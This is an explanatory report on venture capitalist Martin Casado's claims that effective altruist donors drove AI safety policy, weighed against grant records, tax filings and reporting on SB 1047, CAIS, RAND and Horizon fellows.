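# Martin Casado's criticism of effective altruist funding behind AI safety policy

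## What did Casado say about the money behind AI safety policy?

Martin Casado is a general partner at the Silicon Valley venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), where he leads investment in computing infrastructure. He worked on physics simulations at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, took a doctorate at Stanford and co-founded the networking company Nicira, which VMware bought in 2012 for $1.2 billion, according to the notes to Summation's *a16z's Martin Casado*. In 2024 he became a leading opponent of SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety, and his case against it was partly about who had funded the campaign for it.

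Many of those people have ties to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Part of the movement treats catastrophic risk from AI as a leading priority, especially existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Open Philanthropy, a major grantmaker in this field, gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It is now called Coefficient Giving and still describes the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, as its largest funding partner. Open Philanthropy has funded the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit directed by Dan Hendrycks that does research and advocacy on AI risk. A separate lobbying body, the CAIS Action Fund, co-sponsored SB 1047. In California, a bill's sponsor is an outside organisation that proposes it or helps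 to draft and promote it. The bill's author is the legislator who carries it, in this case State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco.

SB 1047 applied to AI models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. Developers would have had to test these models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and take steps against those risks. A developer that neglected these duties could have been liable if a catastrophe followed. The Senate first passed the bill in May 2024. In late August the Assembly passed an amended version 48 to 16, according to Scott Aaronson's *In Support of SB 1047*, and the Senate agreed to the changes 30 to 9. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024 and instead convened an expert working group on the most advanced models.

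### The August 2024 interview

Casado made his fullest known statement about the money in an interview with the podcast hosts Aarthi Ramamurthy and Sriram Krishnan. They recorded it the week before the Assembly vote on SB 1047 and published it within minutes of the vote as *SB 1047 passes the CA house*. The setting was friendly. Krishnan worked with Casado at Andreessen Horowitz and told listeners at the start that he thought the bill was harmful, though he promised to present the other side's arguments. Casado's remarks on funding take up about two minutes of the nearly hour-long interview, and he made them after Ramamurthy asked what motivated the bill and who was funding it.

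By then he had already laid out his main objection, which has nothing to do with donors. He argued that lawmakers should write new rules for a technology only when they understand its marginal risk, the danger it adds beyond what existing tools already allow. In his view, the early internet had met that standard because it brought new kinds of attacks, such as the Morris worm, but AI had not met it as of 2024. He cited Dawn Song, a Berkeley computer scientist who had advised Hendrycks, for the view that the marginal risk of AI was still a research question. Because he thought the bill had so little evidence behind it, he needed some other explanation for how close it had come to becoming law, and the story about money supplies one.

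Casado traced the belief in existential risk from AI to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014. He said he loved the book, but complained that it was about "a platonic ideal of AI", a thought experiment not based on any particular system. Bostrom also wrote it before ChatGPT and before the transformer, the 2017 neural network design that made today's chatbots possible. The book gave rise to a movement to protect humanity from AI, which Casado said passed for years as "a lark for rich, smart people". Then OpenAI began to show strong results, and people transferred their fears about Bostrom's hypothetical AI to real systems.

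Casado described a "pretty large funding apparatus" and named four donors: Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google; Moskovitz; Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype; and, "to some extent", Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn. He said Schmidt was behind the executive order on AI that President Biden signed in October 2023. He also said some of the donors' money went to an institute whose website gave its purpose as protecting humanity from existential risk. The institute appears in Sriram Krishnan's transcript as the "California AI Institute", but it must be CAIS, because Casado soon mentions "CAIS" as though he had already introduced it, connects it with Hendrycks, and calls it and Wiener the two "prime actors" behind the bill.

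How much of this could a listener check? One link was already on record, since Fortune (2024) had reported in July that Open Philanthropy funded CAIS. The rest is looser. Casado gave no amounts, dates or grants. He did not say which of the four men had paid CAIS, so that a listener might suppose all of them had, and he did not separate CAIS from the Action Fund that actually sponsored the bill. For the remark about Schmidt and the executive order he offered no support, and neither host asked for any. Krishnan's next question made a joke of the subject. He had seen a post about Andreessen Horowitz and its tech billionaires, he said, and wanted to know when Casado had become one. (Casado replied later that he was no billionaire, that nobody at the firm had told him to speak up, and that he was not paying others to do so.)

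Others had already made the charge. Politico had published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* the previous October, about congressional and agency staff whose salaries Open Philanthropy paid. Fortune reported that in July 2024 Garry Tan, the head of the startup investor Y Combinator, had criticized EA in response to a list of EA-affiliated groups that supported SB 1047. Casado added the claim that a particular bill could be traced back to a philosopher's book through a handful of fortunes.

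The first part of that line proves less than Casado wanted it to. If the worry is older than the transformer, nobody derived it from tests of current models, but it may still apply to them. Whether it does depends on what the models can do, which is again the question of marginal risk. The early date also counts against a more cynical reading of the donors, because by Casado's own account the belief came before the money.

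### Baptists and bootleggers

Casado called the arrangement a classic case of "Baptists and bootleggers", a phrase he credited to "Marc", evidently Marc Andreessen, the firm's co-founder. The phrase goes back to the economist Bruce Yandle, who used it in 1983 to explain why some regulations attract supporters with nothing else in common. His example was laws in parts of the United States that closed liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws because they thought it wrong to sell alcohol on the Sabbath, and bootleggers profited because their legal competitors had to close. The two groups need not conspire or even meet. Baptists give politicians a respectable reason to pass the law, while bootleggers have a steady interest in keeping it, and the resulting rule may suit the bootleggers better than it suits the public.

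An argument of this kind needs both groups, but Casado was sure only of the Baptists, meaning the funders and the people around them, whom he described as tied up with effective altruism. "I think they really believe," he said twice. He criticized them for presuming that they knew better than everyone else and could therefore write the rules. He did not accuse them of seeking profit.

Casado had more trouble identifying the bootleggers. He turned to Wiener, paused to praise Hendrycks as a researcher, then praised Wiener's work on housing and LGBTQ issues. He said Wiener had no background in AI and had made the bill his reason for being despite heavy opposition. But a bootlegger gains from the rule, and Casado didn't name anything Wiener stood to gain. He also said the senator probably believed AI needed regulating, which makes Wiener sound more like a badly informed Baptist.

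Half an hour later, Casado said he thought the amendments to the bill proposed by Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, would work in Anthropic's favour. He reasoned that they would require developers to make their best effort at safety, leaving courts to decide what that meant. He expected courts to look to the company that spends the most on safety, which he took to be Anthropic, so a smaller firm that could not match that spending would be liable. This would be "good for Anthropic, but bad for the rest of us". He compared it to GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, which in his view had entrenched the big social networks because startups could not afford to comply.

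This is the full bootlegger mechanism, and it deserves a serious answer as an argument about a rule's effects. But as an account of who was behind SB 1047, it conflicts with facts that Casado himself supplied. He called Anthropic's letter on the bill so noncommittal that "it probably cancels itself out". OpenAI, another large developer that might have gained from rules too expensive for smaller rivals, opposed the bill.

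Asked about Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who had written a long essay on the rapid approach of very powerful AI, Casado said he could not understand why the people most afraid of AI went to work on it. He added that some of them were investing in the organisations that built it. He called this a "very weird dissonance". His own frame suggests that a donor who fears AI and also owns part of an AI company could be both a Baptist and a bootlegger, but Casado did not draw that conclusion, and he named no investor.

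### Three origins for one bill

Casado gave two other explanations for SB 1047 in that conversation. About nine minutes before he discussed the donors, Krishnan asked him where the bill came from, and he answered that "California wants to be the EU when it comes to tech policy". He said the EU was preparing AI rules, California wanted to follow, and its legislators imitated Biden's executive order, which had used the same threshold of 10^26 operations. Washington later softened its position, he said, but California did not. He mentioned no donor or institute in this answer. Near the end, when Krishnan asked why he took the matter so personally, Casado called the bill "a political gambit by one person" and said no real understanding of the issues lay behind it.

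The three accounts are partly compatible. Casado could say that Brussels and Washington provided the model for the bill, donors paid for the organisation that pushed it, and Wiener sponsored it out of ambition. His remark about Schmidt connects two of these accounts. If Schmidt was behind the executive order, then private money influenced the text that California copied as well as the group that lobbied for the bill. That would be a much stronger claim about funding than the one about CAIS, but he gave no evidence for it.

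Casado's accounts differ on what would have happened without the money. If California habitually imitates Europe, some bill like this was likely anyway. If SB 1047 was Senator Wiener's own gambit, he might have found other allies and another draft. The funding is essential only in Casado's account of the donors' role. His view of Wiener also shifts, from someone who sincerely thinks AI needs regulation to someone making a political play. Some inconsistency is to be expected in an hour of unscripted talk, especially when the questions are worded differently. Still, when Krishnan asked him directly where the bill came from, Casado talked about Europe.

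He also said that the bill's backers had kept it "pretty secret until pretty late in process", which fits the idea of a quiet network better than it fits the bill's timeline. Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and the Senate passed it on 21 May by 32 votes to 1. Casado's colleagues Midha and Harris (2024) wrote in *California's Senate Bill 1047* on 6 June that the bill "wasn't garnering much attention" before that vote. Few people in the industry had been watching, which would explain the surprise without any secrecy.

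### After the veto

Casado's language about money grew milder after SB 1047 failed. Brice reported in *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation conversation anymore* (2024) that Casado, speaking at a Fortune conference in San Francisco on 10 December 2024, called SB 1047 the worst of the many AI bills then before American legislatures. He objected to the liability it placed on developers, which he considered a break with 30 to 40 years of software policy. According to Brice's report, he admitted to a venture capitalist's bias, but the report includes no comments from him about donors.

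Four days later Fortune published a commentary by Casado, *a16z partner Martin Casado: Base AI policy on evidence, not existential angst*. He refers to the funders only as "well-funded organizations concerned with existential risk", and lists them beside industry groups worried about jobs and copyright and policymakers who feel that they acted too late on social media. He writes that all three turn even narrow proposals into shouting matches, which drown out concern about overreach. He names no donor, and mentions neither effective altruism nor CAIS. In August he had used the money to explain where a bill came from, but in December he used it, at most, to explain why one side was loud. That doesn't necessarily mean he had changed his mind, since a signed article is more guarded than a podcast and there was no longer a bill to defeat.

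In 2025 the theme continues mostly as a complaint about how AI is debated. The notes to Casado, Midha and Torenberg's *The State of American AI Policy* (2025), an a16z podcast of 15 August, list among its topics how and why discussion of AI "got captured by doomerism", a scornful word for the belief that AI will end in disaster. "Captured" suggests someone was responsible, but the notes do not name anyone, and the wording may be the firm's and not Casado's. In The Generalist's *Why a16z's Martin Casado believes the AI boom still has years to run* (2025), he recalled his "small taste of politics" the year before, which he attributed to a belief that "there was nobody defending AI from a policy standpoint".

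He developed that thought in January 2026 in a16z's *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, a conversation with two of the firm's policy staff. He said that when the firm first took up AI policy, the debate was "so lopsided" that one side had no representation. Academics, who had spoken up for open research in earlier disputes over software, were "basically silent", and some venture capitalists had turned against innovation, which he said he had never seen before. "We can talk about why that was," he said, and moved on. In the first forty minutes, he does not name a donor or bring up effective altruism.

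In August 2024, Casado explained the one-sided debate by stressing how much money one side had, but by 2026 he was stressing the other side's absence. This later explanation fits poorly with his earlier account of the fight over SB 1047. He had said that very few people supported the bill and that the outcry against it, from academics and students among others, was enormous. Perhaps in 2026 he meant to describe the months before that fight began.

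David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became an adviser to President Trump, made a harsher version of the charge in late 2025, writing on X about a "Doomer Industrial Complex". According to Fortune (2025), Sacks put the funding at $1 billion and argued that EA billionaires had manufactured the public's distrust of AI. In 2024, Casado gave no total, called the donors sincere, and was discussing how a bill came to be written, not public opinion.

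Casado's posts on X are the least documented part of the record. Krishnan remarked in August 2024 on how worked up his colleague had become there, so Casado was clearly arguing about the bill on X at the time, and he may have said more about donors in those posts than in any interview. His statements that can be dated and read in context come from podcasts, one conference appearance and one signed article, and he names the funders only in the August 2024 interview.

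## What did reporters find about effective altruist money in Washington?

Ten months before Casado spoke of a "funding apparatus", Brendan Bordelon, who covers technology lobbying for Politico, began publishing articles about one in Washington. The first, in mid-October 2023, was the article on staff funded by Open Philanthropy. In December he wrote about the role of the RAND Corporation, a large think tank, in President Biden's executive order on AI, and then about the culture clash that effective altruists had caused in the capital. His February 2024 article was about lobbying. Casado is not known to have cited any of these articles, but they cover many of the same subjects as his criticism.

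### Fellows in Senate offices

Lazzaro (2023) summarised the October findings for Fortune in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. Open Philanthropy was paying more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Then-Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer's three main lieutenants on AI legislation, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a fellow working on AI or a closely related issue. So did Richard Blumenthal, who had just proposed a licensing system for AI developers. His fellow had come straight from a job at OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security, on the House Science Committee and on the Senate Commerce Committee.

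The programme had started inside Open Philanthropy, which advertised for its first fellows in 2021. Under that year's terms, successful applicants took eight weeks of part-time training and had two more months to find a host. Those bound for Congress trained full-time for three weeks with a partner organisation. Fellows then worked full-time for six or twelve months, with the chance of a second term. For the following year's group, Open Philanthropy's *Technology Policy Fellowship* listed a standard stipend of $105,000, or $70,000 for junior fellows, plus $15,000 a year towards health care. The work in Congress included preparing for hearings, building coalitions and drafting legislation, so a senator could get much of the work of an extra staff member without paying for one.

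Open Philanthropy set aside $2,869,940 to support 15 fellows in the 2022 group, a sum later press reports described as "almost $3 million". Ten fellows worked at think tanks and other nonprofits, three in federal agencies and two in Congress, in Heinrich's office and on a Senate Commerce subcommittee. The programme covered biosecurity as well as AI, and one fellow helped run the health department's distribution of free Covid tests and masks. The group was smaller and more mixed than Politico's headline about a network that "took over Washington" would suggest, though more senators had fellows by the time of Bordelon's article.

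Remco Zwetsloot, who ran the first round, turned it into a separate nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, in 2022. Critics suspected that Open Philanthropy still had a say in choosing and placing fellows. Its spokesman, Mike Levine, denied this. According to The New American, a conservative magazine that summarised the Politico article, Levine said Horizon's founders had worked as consultants to Open Philanthropy only until they could set up their own legal entity and pay the fellows themselves. Zwetsloot gave much the same account in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), and said the relationship had been hands-off from the beginning. This is plausible for the later groups, but the first group was less clearly independent of the donor. It carried Open Philanthropy's name, Open Philanthropy planned to pay some of the fellows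 directly, and a second term required the agreement of both Open Philanthropy and the host.

A more serious worry is that the fellows might tilt policy towards the donors' interests, whoever pays their salaries. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico that a licensing system would favour the few companies able to comply with it, and that these were the companies in Open Philanthropy's network. Such companies are the bootleggers in Yandle's story, and Casado later said something similar about Anthropic's amendments to SB 1047. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the arrangement a conflict of interest in which the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress", according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. The money came from a philanthropy,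 not an AI company, so the ties to industry were less direct than Stretton suggested. Open Philanthropy had committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic.

Horizon answers that it takes no policy positions, refuses money from donors who want particular outcomes, and leaves each fellow's work to the host. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) also states that the host organisation supervises and directs everything a fellow does. By the time of the Examiner's report, Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and some fellows had published essays against the more apocalyptic claims about AI. That is decent evidence that Horizon doesn't hold its fellows to a single view. But the original call for applicants sought people interested in the long-term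 effects of AI and biotechnology on society, which Open Philanthropy counted among its top priorities. A funder that picks people for what they already care about doesn't need to instruct them. The senators also chose whether to take a fellow.

The Examiner's best example does not show influence. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican from Indiana, hosted a Horizon fellow and in August 2025 introduced a bill to give American customers priority over foreign ones for the most advanced chips. Many effective altruists favour limits on chip sales to China, but so do many national security hawks, so Banks may not have needed persuading. His office did not respond when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill.

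Horizon also says its donors span the ideological spectrum. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a profile based on tax filings, lists 11 funders that gave it $30.1 million between 2022 and 2024. Moskovitz and Tuna's Good Ventures gave about two-fifths, or $11.8 million. Nearly half came through the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which pass on money from donors who can remain anonymous. Horizon clearly has donors besides Moskovitz, but outsiders cannot tell how different they are from him.

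Lazzaro wrote that Open Philanthropy was wielding its influence "covertly". The word doesn't fit well, because the programme advertised for applicants. Paying for fellows in government was not new either. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits do it, and when the American Association for the Advancement of Science offered 30 congressional fellows in 2019, 100 offices were interested. Some writers in the EA movement also thought Politico's article was unfair. They objected that it implied Open Philanthropy was sinister, and that it treated fellows as likely allies of the big AI companies because of who paid them. Others in the movement acknowledged that their funders' closeness to those companies deserved discussion.

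### RAND and the executive order

Biden signed the executive order on 30 October 2023. Its Section 4 required companies developing the most powerful AI models to give the government information about their training and the results of safety tests. In mid-December Bordelon reported that RAND had helped to write the order. Senator Ted Cruz cited Politico's reporting in a letter to RAND that the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published the following September. According to Cruz, Politico had reported that a senior information scientist and others at RAND gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and worked on Section 4 in particular. Cruz added that the order contained all six recommendations that Jeff Alstott of RAND had made to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September 2023.

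Cruz was a hostile source and made some careless errors. He called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of AI companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, which it was not. He also described RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, as a current member of the trust that oversees Anthropic, although VentureBeat had reported that Matheny's membership ended at the end of 2023. But RAND and its critics largely agree on the facts of the drafting. A RAND spokesperson said it had provided initial recommendations for some provisions. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023) reports another defence from the spokesman Jeffrey Hiday, who said that RAND exists to research important topics and share the results.

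An AI researcher who spoke to Politico objected to the "initial recommendations". The researcher argued that RAND would have been giving technical assistance if it had helped officials draft what they already wanted, but that proposing key provisions first made it an "influence operation". Liberty Nation, a conservative site, repeated the charge. The distinction makes sense, but it would condemn much of what think tanks do. Alstott had given his recommendations publicly and under his own name, and the White House was free to ignore them.

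Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million in April 2023, and Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records another $10.5 million that October. Matheny could spend both gifts as he saw fit. He spent the first on a training programme in technology policy and a fund for research that policymakers needed. The second went partly to the same purposes and partly to RAND's graduate school and a new centre on China. The second gift probably paid for little of the order's drafting, because it came in the month Biden signed it. The first could have paid for some, though Open Philanthropy does not mention the order in describing either gift. Open Philanthropy also gave RAND $14 million for its work on biosecurity.

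Donors who make gifts of this kind don't control particular recommendations, but they can still choose who spends the money. Open Philanthropy knew Matheny well. He had founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, which received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Matheny then worked in the Biden White House from March 2021 to June 2022 and brought in Ben Buchanan from CSET to help with AI policy. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, but the federal government reimbursed it every month, so the arrangement differed from the fellowships. Buchanan told the Examiner that he followed all legal and ethics rules and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff.

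Matheny told a RAND meeting in October 2023 that its analyses had "informed" new export controls and an executive action due the following week. A RAND spokesperson has since said that Matheny had no role in writing the order. Both statements can be true, since RAND's research could have reached the White House without its chief executive drafting anything. Together with the RAND drafts, they are fairly strong evidence that people at an institution that received Open Philanthropy money affected the order. They are weaker evidence that Open Philanthropy itself did, because Alstott and Matheny might have given the same advice with another donor's money.

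### Was Eric Schmidt behind the order?

Casado had said so in August 2024, but the RAND reporting points to Moskovitz. Schmidt had other connections to the Biden White House. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) drew on Politico reporting by Alex Thompson about the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Schmidt Futures, Schmidt's philanthropic initiative, had indirectly paid Marc Aidinoff's salary while he worked at the office, where he later became chief of staff, and it had similar arrangements for other staff. Winters also noted that Schmidt had invested heavily in AI companies. In December 2022, Thompson reported that Schmidt was helping to fund dozens of jobs across the administration.

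Casado may have had this in mind, and it does make Schmidt a donor with unusual access. But Winters was writing nineteen months before Biden signed the order, and Schmidt's paying for staff in a White House office does not show that he was behind it. Casado would have had stronger evidence for saying that Moskovitz's money supported a think tank that helped write the order.

That version would also have served his argument about California better. SB 1047 and the order shared a computing threshold, which appears in Section 4 of the order, the part RAND reportedly worked on most. Open Philanthropy may therefore have influenced the bill through RAND and the order. The weakest part of this account is the origin of the threshold, because Cruz did not say who chose it, even though he had a strong motive to blame RAND.

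### The culture clash and the lobbyists

Bordelon's article at the end of December 2023 dealt more with people than with grants. He wrote that "a small army of adherents" to effective altruism had descended on the capital, and quoted an anonymous biosecurity researcher who called the EA-linked funders "an epic infiltration". VentureBeat's reporter had similarly found, while writing about AI security, that three sources had close ties to the movement. These ties matter more than the anonymous remark, which is not very informative, but they make the role of money harder to judge, since people who have spent years in the same groups may hold the same views whoever employs them.

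The new groups did not all depend on the same donor. In October 2023, Semafor reported that Rethink Priorities was funding the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Rethink Priorities, a think tank with EA links, had received $2.7 million from Open Philanthropy to study AI governance. But Eric Gastfriend, a co-founder of another new group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, said he was funding it entirely himself.

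By February 2024, Bordelon was writing about "AI doomsayers" who had stepped up their lobbying with billionaires' money. Later that year, Politico reported that industry lobbyists, including Andreessen Horowitz, had gained the upper hand. Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz's Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (2026) reported that by February 2026, top White House officials and senior Republican aides regularly called Casado's firm before any other outsider when considering moves that could affect technology companies' AI plans.

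Casado's later recollection of a lopsided debate therefore fits Washington in autumn 2023 much better than in summer 2024, though it needs some qualification even for 2023. Lazzaro noted that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft had spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, but that total covered all issues, not only AI.

Bordelon could establish who paid the fellows and who sent drafts to the White House, but not what senators or officials would have done without those fellows and drafts. His 2023 articles are even weaker evidence about SB 1047, because they cover federal offices and think tanks and were published before the bill existed. A fellow on Senator Heinrich's staff had no part in writing California law. Connecting the donors with that bill requires looking at the groups that sponsored it in Sacramento.

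## Did effective altruist funders drive SB 1047?

Three organisations sponsored SB 1047: the CAIS Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. A release from Wiener's office on the California State Senate site publicly named all three. Casado's account of the donors mainly concerns the CAIS Action Fund and its sister organisation, CAIS. His account is right only if effective altruists funded the campaign and the people they funded, more than Wiener, were the source of the bill. The evidence about who funded the campaign is much stronger than the evidence about where the bill came from.

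### Grants to CAIS

Under American tax law, CAIS is a charity that may do only limited lobbying, and private foundations may not earmark grants to it for lobbying. The Action Fund is a social welfare organisation, so it can lobby as much as it likes in pursuit of its mission, but its donors get no tax deduction, and the public copies of its tax returns leave out their names. A gift to the Action Fund pays for lobbying directly, though a gift to CAIS may still help a lobbying campaign indirectly, for instance by paying researchers whose work the lobbyists cite.

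According to Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety* and Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety*, which are pages from the two organisations' grant records, Open Philanthropy made four grants to CAIS before the bill existed:

| Date | Amount | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | $5,160,000 | General support |
| February 2023 | $1,433,000 | A research fellowship for philosophers, a workshop and competition prizes |
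| April 2023 | $4,025,729 | General support |
| October 2023 | $1,866,559 | "Exit grant" for about a year of operating costs |

These add up to about $12.5 million. Pirate Wires (2024), a technology publication critical of the bill, put the figure at around $10 million, which is roughly the sum of the first three. CAIS's revenue from 2022 to 2024 was about $33 million, according to tax figures on Longterm Wiki (2026), so Open Philanthropy probably supplied a little over a third of it.

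None of the four grant descriptions mentions SB 1047, and the last grant came four months before Wiener introduced it. An exit grant gives an organisation time to find other donors, so Open Philanthropy apparently planned to stop funding CAIS. But a year's operating costs from October 2023 would have lasted until just after the veto, so the money probably helped keep CAIS running throughout the fight over the bill. Open Philanthropy also knew that CAIS did more than research. In November 2022 it described the group's work as technical research and "field-building", meaning efforts to draw people into the subject, and by April 2023 it had added "advocacy".

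CAIS also received money from FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange of Sam Bankman-Fried, one of effective altruism's best-known donors until FTX collapsed in November 2022. Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023) reported on a court motion in which the bankrupt company said it had transferred at least $6.5 million to CAIS in 2022. FTX wanted to subpoena information about the payments to help trace its assets. The sum was large for CAIS, which reported revenue of $6.7 million that year. Bankman-Fried cannot have been paying for SB 1047, because FTX went bankrupt more than a year before the bill was introduced.

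### Who paid for the Action Fund?

Jaan Tallinn's funding was much more directly connected to the bill. The Action Fund was formed in July 2023 and received $718,870 in contributions by the end of that year, according to its tax return on Intellispect, a site that republishes such filings. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023), which recommends grants for Tallinn and a few other donors, lists a $600,000 advance from Tallinn to the Action Fund in the second half of 2023. If the money arrived before January, Tallinn supplied more than four-fifths of the Action Fund's 2023 contributions.

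In 2024 the Action Fund's contributions rose to $3,532,366, according to its return on Siviq. Tallinn's grants that year came to $2,621,000, about three-quarters of the total if the Action Fund received all of it that year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists the larger grant, of $1,621,000. Tallinn had already paid $1,120,000 of it when the announcement appeared, but some of the rest may have come after the veto. The names of the Action Fund's other donors are not public, and they could include Moskovitz.

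The smaller grant, of $1 million, is better evidence of what Tallinn wanted. It came from an Initiative Committee on which Tallinn sits. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the committee approaches groups it thinks can advance its priorities rather than waiting for applications. Tallinn and a few advisers had therefore picked out a lobbying organisation and offered it money.

Every one of these grants was for "general support". The Survival and Flourishing Fund sometimes records a narrower purpose, as in 2024, when it listed $300,000 to CAIS for research relevant to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency that runs American export controls. No grant in these records names SB 1047, but anyone who gave the Action Fund general support in 2024 was helping to pay for the campaign in Sacramento. The group existed to influence policy, and SB 1047 is the only bill mentioned in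 its return for that year. It spent $501,237 on outside lobbyists in 2024, though some of that lobbying may have been in Washington.

### Who approached whom?

Nathan Calvin, the Action Fund's senior policy counsel, described the bill's origin on 19 August 2024 in an interview with 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist careers organisation. He said Wiener became interested in AI risk through conversations with people in San Francisco. Wiener then put out an "intent bill", a short text that sets out what a legislator hopes to do, and looked for organisations to help turn it into detailed legislation. He contacted the three eventual sponsors, who Calvin said put "technical meat on the bones".

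Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, gave a similar account after the veto. He quoted a New York Times report that Wiener got the idea from "A.I. salons" he attended in San Francisco in 2023. Alexander also recalled that a former girlfriend had once explained AI risk to a state senator and later heard that the senator had taken it to heart. He credited the three sponsors with many of the bill's specifics. Neither Calvin nor Alexander is neutral, since Calvin worked for a sponsor and Alexander was one of six people on the panel that recommended about $1.5 million of Tallinn's money for the Action Fund in 2024.

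Calvin's statements also leave the order of events unclear. He told Pirate Wires that CAIS had set up the Action Fund "partially" because Wiener had contacted it and it wanted a body that could do more direct policy work. But the Action Fund dates from July 2023, and Wiener did not publish his intent bill until September. Wiener and CAIS were probably talking before he announced the bill, and CAIS may have influenced it as well as the later text. By Calvin's account, though, Wiener contacted CAIS first.

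The policy writer Dean Ball was more critical. In *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, he called Hendrycks the "intellectual driving force" behind the bill and wrote that CAIS had drafted it "in all but name". Calvin's own description supports much of this, because most of the dispute was over the technical detail. Calvin added that Wiener was deeply involved in that detail and wanted to be sure he agreed with it. Both men could be right, because a sponsor that writes most of a bill still needs a legislator who wants one.

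Ball thought effective altruists had won Wiener over years earlier, through housing. Open Philanthropy had given about $5 million to the YIMBY ("yes in my back yard") movement, which campaigns for more homes. California YIMBY had received $500,000 of this by the time it sponsored a Wiener housing bill, which became law in 2021. This history may explain why Wiener was willing to listen to effective altruists, but it explains little else, because by Ball's account he had championed house-building since at least 2018, and a grant to a housing group gave no one control over his views on AI.

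Ball's other explanation, which doesn't involve donors, is that California's legislators see themselves as America's technology regulators. He quoted a post in which Wiener wrote, about net neutrality, that "Congress won't act". Casado gave a similar answer when Krishnan asked him where the bill came from. Calvin supports another part of Casado's answer. He said SB 1047 was meant to pick up where Biden's executive order had left off, and that it covered the same kinds of risk, including AI systems that escape human control.

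Of the other two sponsors, Encode Justice, a youth group founded by teenagers, received only $50,000 from Tallinn in the 2024 round, though it got $516,000 the following year, after the bill had failed. Economic Security California Action belongs to a progressive network concerned with sharing the benefits of AI. Alexander credits the network with CalCompute, the bill's plan for a public computing cluster for academics and others, and says somebody made a deal to combine its wishes with those of the AI safety groups. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's lists from late 2023 onwards show no grant to it. One part of SB 1047 therefore came from people with a different aim and, as far as these records show, no money from Tallinn.

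Without the Action Fund, Wiener would probably still have carried a bill on AI safety, but it might have been vaguer and might not have reached the governor. Tallinn's money bought expertise and lobbying for a senator who was already looking for help, so it did have influence, but less than Casado described.

### The four donors Casado named

Tallinn fits Casado's account best. He was an early investor in Anthropic, which makes him a better example of a donor with both fears about AI and a financial interest in it than anyone Casado discussed. Moskovitz partly fits because he was the main source of Open Philanthropy's money for CAIS, but the grant records don't show what he thought of SB 1047. By 2026 he was giving through the Survival and Flourishing Fund alongside Tallinn. Dozens of groups received money from both men in that year's round, but CAIS received money only from Tallinn.

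Eric Schmidt does not appear in any of these records as a donor to CAIS or the Action Fund. He wrote a paper on AI strategy with Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang, then the head of Scale AI, but they published it in March 2025, months after SB 1047 failed.

Reid Hoffman, one of the four men in the "funding apparatus," opposed the bill, as Casado did. Alexander names Hoffman and Garry Tan as two of the bill's influential billionaire opponents in Silicon Valley.

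### Hendrycks and Gray Swan

Other critics went further than Casado and said that Hendrycks could profit from the bill. He had co-founded Gray Swan, a company that makes tools for testing and protecting AI models. It launched publicly on 16 July 2024, while SB 1047 was before the Assembly. Three days later, Pirate Wires reported that Gray Swan's products seemed well placed to supply the audit data the bill would require. This was a much clearer case of a possible bootlegger than any Casado offered, because Hendrycks's organisation had helped to write the bill and he owned part of a company that might sell compliance with it.

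Hendrycks replied on X that the bill called for audits like those done by the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers, which would check whether a developer had done what it claimed, not whether its testing was good enough. Pirate Wires also quoted him as saying that Gray Swan did not intend to offer such audits. Gray Swan said that it would not become a compliance auditor and that its business did not depend on the bill. It added that Hendrycks would give up his entire stake "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict". Fortune (2024) reported that he planned to stay on as an unpaid adviser. Alexander valued the equity Hendrycks gave away at about $20 million.

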